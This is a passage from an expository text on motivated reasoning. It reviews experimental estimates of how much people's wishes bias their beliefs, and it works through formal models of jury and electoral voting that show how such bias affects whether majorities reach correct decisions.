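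Across the five topics, participants were still 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer was politically congenial. Controlling for prior beliefs about the topic reduced this gap to 8.1 points. Survey questions measure priors only roughly, so priors could still explain some of the remaining gap. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also found that people judged evidence in line with their attitudes. It found no significant evidence that numeracy changed this bias, but the data were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

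### Comparing beliefs with a calculated answer

How people judge evidence can differ from what they come to believe. Tappin and colleagues describe an experiment Kunda published in 1987, in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. They rated the research more harshly than other readers did, but still became much more inclined to think they might get the disease.

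Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs before and after new evidence. Participants saw 16 political statements, for example that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump, and gave the probability that each was true. After each answer they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was accurate two thirds of the time. Later they judged the statements again. Someone who starts at 60 per cent and sees TRUE should move to

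(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 0.75.

If she reports 80 per cent, she has updated by 5 points too much. A politically biased person would update too much after congenial signals or too little after uncongenial ones.

The first study had 492 participants in its main analysis. The second had 992, who estimated the signals' accuracy themselves, so the Bayesian calculation allowed for differences in trust. Neither study found much political bias. People who scored well on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian answer. Low scorers in the first study tended to react too much to uncongenial signals and too little to congenial ones, while people in the second study generally reacted too little to both.

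These results are weaker evidence against the weighted average than they look, because the calculation takes the first reported belief as given. Suppose a woman with w = 0.3 wants a statement to be true and reports 60 per cent. Her Bayesian belief must then be about 43 per cent, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.6. A TRUE signal raises her Bayesian belief to 60 per cent and her reported belief to 72, which is 3 points below the 75 that Tappin and colleagues would calculate for her. A FALSE signal lowers her reported belief to 49 per cent, which is 6 points above the 43 they would calculate. She would seem a little slow to learn from either signal, and the only sign of her wish would be the 3-point difference between the two gaps. That difference would be smaller with a smaller w.

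### Changing the order of the evidence

A Bayesian who sees the same pieces of evidence in a different order ends up with the same belief, because each piece multiplies the odds by its own factor and the order of multiplication does not matter. This holds even if one piece changes the meaning of another, as long as she remembers both. In the newest of these tests, Little and Nunnari used this property to study realistic political arguments, whose strength nobody can state as a number.

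In their first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered real ballot propositions, such as a Colorado proposal for ranked-choice voting. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could show truthful endorsements from either party. Some participants saw the endorsements before reading a reason for or against the proposition, and others saw them afterwards. If loyalty makes people dismiss reasons that conflict with their party's position, an endorsement should have more influence when it comes first.

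Support was about 12 points higher when a participant's own party was in favour and the other against than in the opposite case. A Bayesian who thinks her party has good judgement would also follow its endorsements. Showing the endorsements first changed this gap by only −0.8 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that the propositions had little prior partisan meaning, which made it possible to vary the endorsements but may also have given people little to defend.

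Their second experiment, with another 1,500 people, replaced party endorsements with a writing task. Participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition, with a bonus for persuasiveness. Among those who learned their side after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposition ended up about 7 points more favourable to it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side beforehand, the difference was almost 12 points. The extra 4.7 points are hard to explain without motivated reasoning, since both groups read the same kind of information and had the same task. Tests of memory showed no clear effect, but participants who knew their side beforehand were more likely to use the information that supported it.

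Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a clean test must manipulate the wish itself. Assigning sides at random also partly meets this requirement, because a randomly assigned side doesn't come with the years of different reading and different friends that party loyalty does.

There was no order effect in the first experiment. This is evidence against one form of motivated reasoning, in which people filter information as it comes in. It is not evidence against a positive w, because the final belief in the weighted average depends on the total evidence and the wish, not on the order of the evidence.

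Little and Nunnari also describe a 2024 study in which Lilley and Wheaton compared how people update on information presented as fact with how they update on the same information presented as a hypothetical. People have less reason to resist a hypothetical. They updated less when the information was presented as fact, especially when it was unfavourable.

### How large is w?

Thaler's result gives the most direct estimate of w. A participant who wants the answer to be above her guess wants a "greater" message to be true and a "less" message to be false, so her preferred probability of True News is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. If a Bayesian would answer x both times, the weighted average is w + (1 − w)x for the "greater" message and (1 − w)x for the "less" message. These differ by w, so a gap of 9.1 percentage points implies that w is about 0.09.

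The true value could well be higher. The calculation assumes that her wish did not affect her first guess. If it had shifted the guess towards her party's side, the Bayesian part of her belief would favour the opposite side, which would narrow the gap. The calculation also assumes that participants wanted what their party's supporters supposedly want, and wanted to be certain of it. Thaler acknowledges that his design cannot separate how strongly people want an answer from how much they let that wish affect their reasoning.

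The same calculation for people who had to argue gives about 0.07 if they learned their side late and 0.12 if they learned it early. Part of this may be honest persuasion by their own arguments. All these values are far below one half, the point at which even conclusive evidence no longer changes what people think is more likely.

They are also averages, and very different groups can have the same average. If everyone had a w of 0.09, a person who wants B would still favour A once its Bayesian probability passed 0.55, so a single signal with an accuracy of 0.6 would persuade him, but one with an accuracy of 0.52 would not. Thaler's average gap would be the same if 9 per cent of people believed whatever they liked and everybody else were perfectly Bayesian.

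There are reasons to expect a higher w in an election. Thaler's participants could improve their chance of a $10 bonus by being accurate. Kahan and colleagues argue that an ordinary citizen is not harmed by a false belief about climate change, because nothing she does as a voter or consumer affects the risk, but that she could lose her peers' trust by disagreeing with them. Tappin and colleagues caution that the partisan statements they used did not cover entrenched issues such as gun control or affirmative action, where bias may be stronger.

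The considerations conflict for a jury. A juror's mistake can send an innocent person to prison, and she may have to justify her view to the other jurors, which should make her more careful. But once she takes a side in the jury room, she argues for it, and arguing was what produced a clear bias in Little and Nunnari's experiments. She also isn't told how often witnesses like those she heard are right, so her wishes can more easily affect whom she trusts.

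The experiments may also involve a different wish from the one in Acharya and colleagues' model. They mostly study people who want their party to be right or have to defend an assigned side, whereas the model's voters want their own signals to be right. Thaler came closest by asking participants how well they had done compared with others, and on this question they trusted flattering messages more. But wanting to have done well in a quiz still differs from wanting one's first impression of a defendant to be correct, so a w estimated for one may not hold for the other.

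## Majority voting when voters want their own signal to be right

The experiments do not establish how strongly a juror is attached to her first impression, so it helps to know how a jury behaves at every weight on motivation from 0 to 1. Acharya and colleagues work this out for a model in which each voter wants both the group to decide correctly and her own signal to be right. Large groups still reach the correct decision, though motivation makes them more accurate in one state and less accurate in the other.

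### The comparison each juror makes

There are 2N + 1 jurors, so a juror's vote is pivotal when the other 2N split evenly. As before, A is guilt and B is innocence, and both are equally likely. The signal accuracies satisfy q_A ≥ q_B > 1/2. The example is again the jury whose members form the right impression of 80 per cent of guilty defendants and 60 per cent of innocent ones.

A Bayesian with an impression of guilt believes in guilt with probability two thirds. A juror who wants her impression to be right believes in it with probability w + (1 − w) × 2/3, which is 0.77 when w = 0.3. In general, her odds on guilt are q_A + w(1 − q_B) to (1 − w)(1 − q_B). Acharya and colleagues work with the odds against guilt, which they call ψ(w):

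ψ(w) = (1 − w)(1 − q_B) / [q_A + w(1 − q_B)].

In the example this is (1 − w)/(2 + w). It equals one half for a Bayesian and falls to zero as w approaches 1.

She then considers what a tie among her colleagues would imply. Let T_A be the probability of a tie if the defendant is guilty and T_B the probability if he is innocent. A tie multiplies her odds on guilt by T_A/T_B, so she should convict if T_A/T_B is greater than ψ(w) and acquit if it is smaller, and she is indifferent if the two are equal. Her wish affects only ψ(w), because she overestimates the chance that the defendant is guilty but is right about T_A and T_B.

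If the others vote sincerely,

T_A/T_B = [q_A(1 − q_A) / (q_B(1 − q_B))]^N,

which is (2/3)^N in the example. A motivated juror starts with higher odds, so it takes more opposed pairs to change her vote. At w = 0.3 her odds on guilt are 23 to 7, or about 3.3 to 1. Two opposed pairs reduce them to about 1.5 and a third to 0.97. She therefore votes sincerely on a jury of five but has reason to acquit on a jury of seven. Sincere voting stops being an equilibrium when N reaches

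N*(w) = log ψ(w) / log[q_A(1 − q_A) / (q_B(1 − q_B))],

rounded up to a whole number.

| Weight on motivation, w | Belief in guilt after an impression of guilt | Odds on guilt | Jury size at which sincere voting breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 2 to 1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 3.3 to 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 5 to 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 29 to 1 | 19 |

The jury size in the last column grows slowly because the effect of opposed pairs compounds. Even at w = 0.999, where a juror's odds on guilt are about 3,000 to 1, sincere voting breaks down at 41 jurors.

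Jurors with an impression of innocence always acquit. Their impression and their wish for it to be right both favour acquittal, and the implication of a tie either favours it too or at least doesn't outweigh them. If the two accuracies are equal, everyone votes sincerely whatever w is, and motivation makes jurors more confident without changing their votes.

### Acquitting some of the time

On a jury above the threshold size, in an equilibrium where votes matter, each juror with an impression of guilt votes to convict with some probability c, strictly between 0 and 1, and otherwise votes to acquit. It is not an equilibrium for all of these jurors to convict, and if they all acquitted, no one's vote would matter.

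This works because jurors with an impression of guilt now sometimes vote to acquit at random, while jurors with an impression of innocence never vote to convict. A tie among the other jurors therefore suggests that more than half of them had an impression of guilt, so it is weaker evidence of innocence than before.

A colleague votes to convict with probability q_A c if the defendant is guilty and (1 − q_B)c if he is innocent. The ratio T_A/T_B becomes

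{q_A(1 − q_A c) / [(1 − q_B)(1 − (1 − q_B)c)]}^N.

A juror is willing to mix only if she is indifferent, so this must equal ψ(w). Taking the Nth root of both sides and solving for c gives

c = [q_A − ψ(w)^(1/N) (1 − q_B)] / [q_A² − ψ(w)^(1/N) (1 − q_B)²].

In a jury of five Bayesians, each juror would vote to convict about 98 per cent of the time after an impression of guilt. Jurors need not randomise, because it would be the same to a fellow juror if 2 per cent of potential jurors always voted to acquit and nobody knew who they were.

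A higher w lowers ψ(w) and raises c, so motivation pushes jurors towards sincere voting. On a jury of five, any w above 1/13, or about 0.08, is enough to make every juror vote sincerely. Thaler's experiment implied a weight of about 0.09, although for a different kind of wish. On a jury of 101, c rises only from 84.1 per cent for Bayesians to 86.9 per cent at w = 0.9.

Acharya and colleagues consider only equilibria in which jurors with the same impression use the same strategy and every vote has some chance of being pivotal. This restriction excludes the equilibrium in which everyone acquits regardless of the evidence, which exists for every value of w.

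### Guilty and innocent defendants

Five Bayesian jurors convict a guilty defendant 93.0 per cent of the time and acquit an innocent one 69.5 per cent of the time. Five jurors with w = 0.3 vote sincerely, and they convict the guilty 94.2 per cent of the time and acquit the innocent 68.3 per cent of the time. Motivated jurors are less willing to set aside an impression of guilt, so they vote to convict more often, which makes both correct and wrongful convictions more likely.

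Acharya and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Once a jury is large enough for mixing, more motivation raises accuracy in the state with the more accurate signal and lowers it in the other. Full motivation amounts to sincere voting, so sincere voters are more accurate than strategic Bayesians in the first state and less accurate in the second. Acharya and colleagues believe that nobody had pointed this out before.

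Motivated reasoning cannot raise accuracy averaged over the two states. Acharya and colleagues report accuracy separately for each state, but this conclusion follows from McLennan's theorem that when voters share a goal, their best strategy is an equilibrium. Applied to strategies that all voters share, the theorem implies that the Bayesian equilibrium has the highest average accuracy. Motivated voters want the same outcome and have the same evidence as Bayesian voters, so they can at most match that accuracy.

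Suppose that jurors with an impression of guilt become slightly more willing to convict. The extra votes change the verdict only in a tie. If the defendant is guilty, the gain in accuracy is proportional to q_A × T_A, the chance of an impression of guilt times the chance of a tie. If he is innocent, the loss is proportional to (1 − q_B) × T_B. The gain and the loss are equal when T_A/T_B = (1 − q_B)/q_A, which is ψ(0), the value at which Bayesian jurors are indifferent. Motivated jurors go past this point, where each further vote to convict lowers accuracy when the defendant is innocent by more than it raises accuracy when he is guilty.

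The difference in accuracy is very small at first. Average accuracy on the jury of five is 81.27 per cent with Bayesian jurors and 81.23 per cent with sincere jurors. The following figures for 101 jurors come from applying the equilibrium formula to the example.

| w | Chance of convicting after an impression of guilt | Wrong verdict if guilty | Wrong verdict if innocent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
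| 0 | 84.1% | 0.016% | 0.035% | 0.026% |
| 0.3 | 84.6% | 0.011% | 0.041% | 0.026% |
| 0.5 | 85.1% | 0.008% | 0.048% | 0.028% |
| 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.002% | 0.082% | 0.042% |
| 1 | 100% | below 0.001% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Raising w from 0 to 0.3 barely changes the average because accuracy is nearly flat around its maximum. The harm becomes serious only when w is very close to 1.

Average accuracy gives wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equal weight. On the jury of five, motivated jurors gain almost as much accuracy with guilty defendants as they lose with innocent ones, so someone who thought a wrongful acquittal just 6 per cent worse than a wrongful conviction would prefer them to Bayesians. Most people think a wrongful conviction is worse, and by their standard motivation does more harm than the averages suggest. If impressions were more accurate for innocent defendants than for guilty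 ones, motivated jurors would instead convict fewer innocent defendants but acquit more guilty ones.

### Why large juries still get it right

For any value of w, the chance of a correct decision approaches 1 in both states as the jury grows. McLennan's theorem does not cover motivated voters, so Acharya and colleagues prove this directly from the equilibrium.

For any w below 1, a juror's wish gives her high but finite odds on guilt. A tie among sincere voters is evidence of innocence, and this evidence strengthens without limit as the jury grows, because each additional pair of jurors multiplies the odds on guilt by two thirds. In a large enough jury, a tie would outweigh her wish, so she votes almost as a Bayesian would.

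In the formula for c, motivation appears only through ψ(w)^(1/N), which approaches 1 as N grows. At w = 0.9, ψ is about 0.034, but its 50th root is 0.93 and its 500th root is 0.99. So c approaches 1/(1 + q_A − q_B), whatever the weight. In the example the limit is 5/6, and at that limit each juror is right two thirds of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. By the law of large numbers, the probability that the majority is right therefore approaches 1.

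Acharya and colleagues also find how fast the errors disappear. If v is the limiting probability that a single juror votes correctly, the chance of a wrong verdict shrinks in proportion to

[4v(1 − v)]^N / √N.

With v = 2/3, the expression in square brackets is 8/9, so adding two jurors to a large jury cuts the chance of a wrong verdict by roughly a ninth, whether w is 0 or 0.9. The value of w doesn't affect this rate because the difference between a single juror's behaviour and its limit shrinks quickly as the jury grows, in proportion to 1/N.

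Accuracy differs even though the rate is the same. As the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant remains about 2.4 times as high at w = 0.9 as at w = 0. Both chances fall towards zero, so the practical loss of accuracy is modest. Averaged over the two states, 109 jurors with w = 0.9 are as accurate as 101 Bayesians.

When w = 1, however, ψ and all its roots are zero, so a tie never changes anyone's vote and jurors remain sincere in a jury of any size. The jury still becomes accurate as it grows, because sincere jurors are right more than half the time in both states. But v is 0.8 for guilty defendants and 0.6 for innocent ones, and the corresponding factors are 0.64 and 0.96. Adding two jurors therefore reduces the chance of convicting an innocent person by only about 4 per cent, and it would take about 265 such jurors to match the average accuracy of 101 Bayesians. The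 finding that motivation does not affect the rate thus holds only for w below 1, which the proof also requires.

The model also assumes that a juror first forms a motivated belief from her own impression and then updates on the supposed tie exactly as Bayes' rule requires. If she instead first worked out what her impression and a tie would jointly imply, and then averaged the answer with her wish, her belief in guilt would never fall below w. With w at 0.5 or more, she would therefore vote sincerely on a jury of any size. At w = 0.3 she would still start to acquit, but at nine jurors rather than seven.

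Acharya and colleagues use the second order for people who choose in sequence and have seen what others did. A voter only imagines a tie, so the first order is a reasonable assumption for her. But someone reluctant to give up her impression may resist a hypothetical argument against it as much as real evidence. In the jury example, sincere voting also works, so the order affects only how fast errors disappear, but it matters more when sincere voting fails.

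### Impressions that mislead in one state

Sincere voting fails if q_B is below one half. Suppose the police charge only people who look guilty, so that each juror gets an impression of guilt from 80 per cent of guilty defendants and 60 per cent of innocent ones. Then q_A is still 0.8 but q_B is 0.4. The impressions are still informative, since an impression of guilt favours guilt by 4 to 3 and an impression of innocence favours innocence by 2 to 1. But most jurors will have the wrong impression of an innocent defendant.

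Acharya and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that both accuracies exceed one half. Their formulas still describe an equilibrium here, and the following results are calculated from them. As the jury grows, c approaches 1/1.4, or about 71 per cent, for any w below 1. A juror then votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.8/1.4, or 57 per cent, and an innocent one with probability 0.6/1.4, or 43 per cent. The majority therefore tends to be right in both states.

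| w | 101 jurors, correct if guilty | 101 jurors, correct if innocent | 1,001 jurors, correct if innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 91% | above 99.99% |
| 0.9 | above 99% | 73% | above 99.99% |
| 1 | above 99% | 2% | practically 0% |

The assumption that q_B exceeds one half is therefore stronger than necessary when w is below 1. It is enough that q_A and q_B add up to more than 1, which means that an impression of guilt is more common when the defendant is guilty than when the defendant is innocent. When w = 1, the assumption is essential, because if q_B is below one half, adding jurors makes the conviction of an innocent defendant more certain.

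The order of reasoning also matters here. If jurors considered the tie first and then averaged in their wish, those with w of 0.5 or more would all vote sincerely, and large juries would convict nearly every innocent defendant. The reassuring result for strongly motivated jurors therefore depends on their ability to reason about a tie without bias. A juror who never thinks about ties would do the same damage as one with w = 1, even if she had no wish about the verdict.

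### A reward for having voted correctly

Wanting one's impression to be right is similar to wanting to have voted for the right side, but *When Voters Like to be Right* (Midjord, Barraquer and Valasek, 2021) shows that the consequences can be very different. In its model, voters care about the group's decision and also receive a payoff if their own vote turns out to be correct. Hillary Clinton, for example, voted as a senator for military intervention in Iraq and later wrote that she had got it wrong. Many commentators thought the vote contributed to her defeat by Barack Obama in the 2008 presidential primary.

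Midjord and colleagues find that information aggregation can fail even when the payoff rewards only correct votes. Earlier work had shown that small payments for voting a particular way, such as bribes, can corrupt a large electorate.

Suppose that a correct group decision is worth 1 to each voter and a correct vote of her own is worth a further k. If she believes A with probability x after seeing her signal, then her gain from voting for A instead of B is

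x(T_A + k) − (1 − x)(T_B + k).

Without the reward, k is zero and she compares xT_A with (1 − x)T_B. Both products become tiny as the group grows, but she still votes for the alternative with the larger one, so dividing both tie probabilities by a thousand would not change her choice. Motivated reasoning changes x, which multiplies the ratio of the products by a fixed amount, and the evidence in a tie can offset this change.

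The reward does not depend on a tie. As the group grows, T_A and T_B approach zero while k stays the same, so her gain approaches k(2x − 1). In a large enough group, she votes for A if x is above one half and for B if it is below, regardless of what a tie would imply. Among the 101 Bayesian jurors, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 7,000 if the defendant is guilty and 1 in 3,600 if he is innocent. A juror with nothing else at stake can base her vote on those rare cases, but even a small reward for voting correctly would matter more to her.

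This can make everyone ignore their signals. In one of their examples, A has a prior probability of 80 per cent and signals are 75 per cent accurate in both states. After signal b, the odds on A are still 4 to 3 (0.8 × 0.25 to 0.2 × 0.75), so a voter who wants the reward votes for A whichever signal she sees. In a large committee everybody does this, and the group always chooses A. Without the reward, those who see b would vote for B often enough for a large group to be almost always right.

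With a reward worth half as much as a correct group decision, Midjord and colleagues find that the last equilibrium in which votes carry information disappears at about 23 members. In a committee of 25, for example, a voter who sees b gives up 0.5 × (4/7 − 3/7), or 0.071, in expected reward by voting for B. Her vote changes the decision only if the other 24 split evenly, which has a probability of at most 16.1 per cent, and voting for B helps only if the state is B, which she believes with probability 3/7. She can therefore gain at most 0.069 from improving the group's decision, which is less than the reward she gives up.

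A committee that always chooses A is right 80 per cent of the time, whereas the majority would be right 99.5 per cent of the time in either state if 23 members voted sincerely. The change is abrupt because votes for B become less worthwhile as other members stop casting them. Midjord and colleagues chose the numbers to be realistic for the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. Estimates from those committees' votes put the chance that a member's signal is wrong at between 17.5 and 27.5 per cent, and the prior probability that a drug is good at between 44 and 84 per cent.

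The reward does not always do harm. Let π be the prior probability of A, p the accuracy of the signals in both states, and k_A and k_B the rewards for correct votes in the two states. Large committees aggregate information if

[π/(1 − π)] × (k_A/k_B)

lies strictly between (1 − p)/p and p/(1 − p). In the example, the limits are 1/3 and 3, while equal rewards give a value of 4. Making the reward for a correct vote in state B more than a third larger than the reward in state A would bring the value below 3 and solve the problem. If the prior is even and the rewards are equal, the value is 1, which always lies between the limits. The reward then even helps, because voters have a reason to use their signals when their votes cannot affect the outcome. It thereby rules out the equilibrium in which everyone votes the same way regardless of the evidence.

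Midjord and colleagues show that, for some priors and accuracies, the problem persists when some people value the reward more than others, or when the reward depends on how many others voted correctly. Experts may gain more from being right when most others were wrong, as the few who predicted the 2008 financial crisis did. This encourages some members to vote against the majority, but never enough to restore information aggregation.

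In the earlier jury with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, an impression of either kind makes the corresponding state more likely, so a reward leads a large jury to vote sincerely. For 101 jurors, a reward worth about 1 per cent of the value of a correct verdict is enough to make sincere voting an equilibrium. The jury remains accurate, but no more so than with w = 1. In the jury with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4, jurors again follow their impressions. A reward of about 3 per cent is enough to make 101 jurors convict 98 per cent of innocent defendants, compared with 27 per cent under motivated reasoning with w = 0.9.

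In this last case a different voting rule would help. About 80 per cent of sincere jurors vote to convict if the defendant is guilty and 60 per cent if he is innocent, so a large jury would nearly always be right if conviction required 70 per cent of the votes. Midjord and colleagues prove more generally that a suitable threshold exists when more voters follow their signals than vote against them. No threshold would help the committee whose members all vote for A, because their votes contain no information.

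The result of Acharya and colleagues therefore depends on their assumption that a voter uses her biased belief only to help the group decide correctly. If she also enjoys having voted for the right side, or fears blame for having voted for the wrong one, in a large group she will vote for whichever alternative she thinks is more likely to be right. Such motives seem realistic for a politician with a public voting record. They are less obvious for a juror in a secret ballot, although she may still care privately whether she was right.

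Motivated reasoning can undo the harm the reward causes if voters also want their own signals to be right. In the committee with a prior of 80 per cent, a Bayesian who sees b believes A with probability 4/7. A member who wants her signal to be right believes A with probability (1 − w) × 4/7, which is below one half if w exceeds 1/8. She then thinks she is more likely to earn the reward by voting for B. If all the members are like her, they vote sincerely, and the majority is again right more than 99 per cent of the time with 23 members. This calculation combines two separately developed models, and the majority does this well only because members overrate their own signals. If they all wanted A to be true instead, motivated reasoning would strengthen their reason to ignore those signals.

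## Majority voting when voters want a particular answer to be true

Someone who supports a policy usually wants it to work, whatever evidence she sees. In an election, this wish can do more harm than wanting one's own signal to be right, because it can make a voter ignore her signal. The belief formula from Acharya and colleagues applies to such voters, although they do not study this case. The results below on camps of voters are calculations from that formula, not published theorems.

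Suppose that both states are equally likely and that signals have the same accuracy q in each. A Bayesian who sees b gives A a probability of 1 − q. A voter who wants A gives it w + (1 − w)(1 − q). If she votes for whichever state she thinks more likely, without considering what a tie would imply, she votes for A despite her signal once

w > (q − ½)/q.

At q = 0.7 the threshold is about 0.29. It is lower for weaker signals (0.17 at q = 0.6) and higher for stronger ones (0.44 at q = 0.9), but it never reaches one half. Below the threshold, the wish makes her more hopeful about A without changing her vote. Above it, she votes for A whichever signal she sees, so her vote carries no information.

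### Camps of unequal size

Let λ_A be the share of voters who want A strongly enough to ignore a b signal, and λ_B the share who want B strongly enough to ignore an a signal. The remaining share, m, votes sincerely and includes Bayesians and people whose wishes are too weak to change their votes. These shares do not depend on which state is true.

If the state is A, the expected share of votes for A is λ_A + mq. If the state is B, the expected share for B is λ_B + mq. A large electorate is almost always right in both states if both shares exceed one half. Since λ_A, λ_B and m add up to 1, this requires

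m(2q − 1) > |λ_A − λ_B|.

The left side is the margin by which the sincere voters favour the truth, and the right side is the larger camp's lead over the smaller one.

If q = 0.7 and 30 per cent of voters always choose A, 20 per cent always choose B and 50 per cent are sincere, A receives 65 per cent of the vote when A is true and 45 per cent when B is true. The majority tends to be right because the sincere voters favour the truth by 20 points, while the A camp leads the B camp by only 10. If the camps are instead 40 and 10 per cent, the A camp leads by 30 points and A wins either way, with 75 per cent of the vote when A is true and 55 per cent when B is true. A large electorate is then right only when A is true, which is half the time, whereas a single sincere voter would be right 70 per cent of the time.

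When B is true, adding voters makes the majority less likely to choose it. A group of 101 voters drawn from the 40/10/50 population chooses B about 16 per cent of the time, by luck, while a group of 1,001 does so less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

If all the strongly motivated voters are on one side, so that a share λ always votes for A and everyone else votes sincerely, A's expected share when B is true is λ + (1 − λ)(1 − q). This is the formula for a motivated voter's belief with λ in place of w, so the majority fails once λ exceeds (q − ½)/q, or 29 per cent at q = 0.7. If 9 per cent of voters believed whatever they liked, that would be enough to produce Thaler's average. Even if all of them wanted A to be true, a large electorate would still be right at any signal accuracy above about 0.55.

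The camp condition is a special case of a more general one in a survey by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999). A large jury is almost always right if each juror's chance of voting to convict exceeds the required share of votes when the defendant is guilty and falls below it when he is innocent. A different voting rule would therefore help here, as it did for jurors with misleading impressions. In the 40/10/50 electorate, A receives 75 per cent of the vote if it is the right choice and 55 per cent if it is not, so requiring 65 per cent for A would work. But whoever sets the rule would have to know how large the camps are, and the camps would have a reason to argue about it.

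### Voters who offset the larger camp

The unmotivated voters can correct the imbalance if they reason as if their votes were decisive. If they vote sincerely in the 40/10/50 electorate, the result is much closer when B is true (55 to 45) than when A is true (75 to 25), so a tie would be strong evidence for B. Unmotivated voters who see signal a therefore have reason to vote for B at least some of the time.

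Let c be the probability that an unmotivated voter with an a signal votes for A. Those with b signals always vote for B. A's expected share is λ_A + mqc if A is true and λ_A + m(1 − q)c if B is true. In a large electorate, voters with a signals can be close to indifferent only if the result is about equally close in both states, which means that the two shares add up to 1. Therefore

c = (1 − 2λ_A)/m.

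In the example, c is 0.4, and A receives 54 per cent of the vote if A is true and 46 per cent if B is true. The majority is now right in both states, although by small margins. The formula gives a positive c only if λ_A is below one half. If more than half of all voters choose A regardless, A wins however the others vote.

In smaller electorates c is somewhat higher, because a tie is weaker evidence. The table gives equilibrium results for 101 voters with q = 0.7.

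| Want A / want B / unmotivated | How unmotivated voters vote | A's share if A is true | A's share if B is true | Majority right if A is true | Majority right if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 20 / 50 | sincerely | 65% | 45% | above 99% | 84% |
| 30 / 20 / 50 | as if decisive | 60% | 43% | 98% | 93% |
| 40 / 10 / 50 | sincerely | 75% | 55% | above 99% | 16% |
| 40 / 10 / 50 | as if decisive | 57% | 47% | 92% | 71% |

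With 1,001 voters, the electorate in the last row is right more than 99 per cent of the time in both states.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, found this kind of offsetting in a different model. Their voters are either partisans, who prefer one candidate whatever the state, or independents, who want the candidate that suits the state. A few independents know the state, and the rest know only how likely each state is. Voters may abstain, and nobody knows exactly how many other voters there are.

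The title refers to the uninformed independents. Suppose they think the status quo is better with probability 90 per cent, and they all vote for it. One of their votes can then matter only if some informed voters have chosen the alternative, which happens only when the alternative is better. So each of them should vote for the alternative, even though she thinks the status quo is probably better. But if they all did that, each would want to switch back to the status quo. They want to let the informed voters decide, and they can do this by abstaining when the partisans are evenly matched.

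When one side has more partisans than the other, just enough uninformed independents vote for the weaker side to cancel the difference, and the rest of them abstain. In one of the paper's examples, 36 per cent of the electorate are partisans of one candidate, 28 per cent are partisans of the other, and 36 per cent are independents, a tenth of whom are informed. Uninformed independents making up 8 per cent of the electorate vote for the weaker side, so both sides have 36 per cent. About 24 per cent of the electorate abstains, and the informed independents, who are 3.6 per cent of the electorate, decide the election.

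In a large electorate, the winner is therefore almost certainly the candidate a fully informed electorate would have chosen. Fey and Kim's (2000) comment on the paper, *The Swing Voter's Curse*, corrected an error in the paper's proof that indifferent uninformed voters prefer to abstain, but the error did not affect the other results. Participants in the experiment in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* also compensated for partisans, though not completely.

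Partisans and motivated voters can cast the same votes for different reasons. If partisans of A are an outright majority, Feddersen and Pesendorfer count A's victory as a success in either state, because the majority would have chosen A even with full information. Motivated voters want the group to choose correctly, so they fail by their own standard if a majority of them elects A when B is true.

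### Motivated voters who consider a tie

Voters in the camps might also reason about a tie. Suppose they first form a motivated belief from their own signal and then update on the tie by Bayes' rule, which is the order Acharya and colleagues assume for voting. At q = 0.7 and w = 0.5, a voter who wants A and sees b puts the odds on A at 0.65 to 0.35, or about 1.9 to 1, before considering the tie. She votes for B if the evidence from the tie favours B by more than that. At w = 0.9 her odds are about 13 to 1. As on the jury, strong enough evidence from a tie can outweigh these odds whenever w is below 1.

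At w = 0.5, this lets the unmotivated voters in a large 40/10/50 electorate vote sincerely, because members of the A camp do the offsetting. A-camp members with a signals always vote for A, while those with b signals vote for A a quarter of the time. A receives 66 per cent of the vote if A is true and 34 per cent if B is true. These margins are wider than when only the unmotivated voters reason about a tie, because the A camp's signals now affect its votes.

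The majority can then be right even if everyone wants A. Suppose that all of 101 voters do, with w = 0.9. If they voted on their beliefs alone, they would choose A unanimously. But a close vote among people who follow their signals would be strong evidence for B when the few exceptions all favour A. In the equilibrium where votes carry information, voters with b signals choose A only about 3 per cent of the time, and the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time in both states. (Unanimous voting for A is again an equilibrium too.)

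As with voters who favour their own signals, this depends on the order of reasoning. If the voters averaged in their wish only after considering a tie, those with w of at least one half would always vote for A.

### How far the theorem on differing preferences applies

A wish of finite strength resembles a difference in preferences, because a Bayesian who thinks that wrongly choosing B is three times as bad as wrongly choosing A also demands extra evidence before voting for B. In *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997) studied large elections among voters with different preferences and noisy private signals. They showed that the fraction of voters whose vote depends on their private information approaches zero as the electorate grows. The election nevertheless has the same outcome as it would if everyone's information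 were public, because the few voters who still respond to their signals are enough to decide it.

Motivated voters satisfy one important assumption of this result, which is that preferences are "monotone". Roughly, this means that a change in the evidence moves all voters in the same direction. Evidence for A makes every motivated voter more inclined to choose A, including those who want B to be true. *Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests* (Heese, 2022) describes the theorem as covering monotone preferences and signals that are independent of one another given the state. *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Bhattacharya, 2013) examines what happens without the restriction on preferences. Kim and Fey (2005) considered voters with directly opposed interests, some wanting A in exactly the state where others want B. They found equilibria in which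 a candidate preferred by a minority almost surely wins in one of the states, leaving up to two thirds of the electorate dissatisfied.

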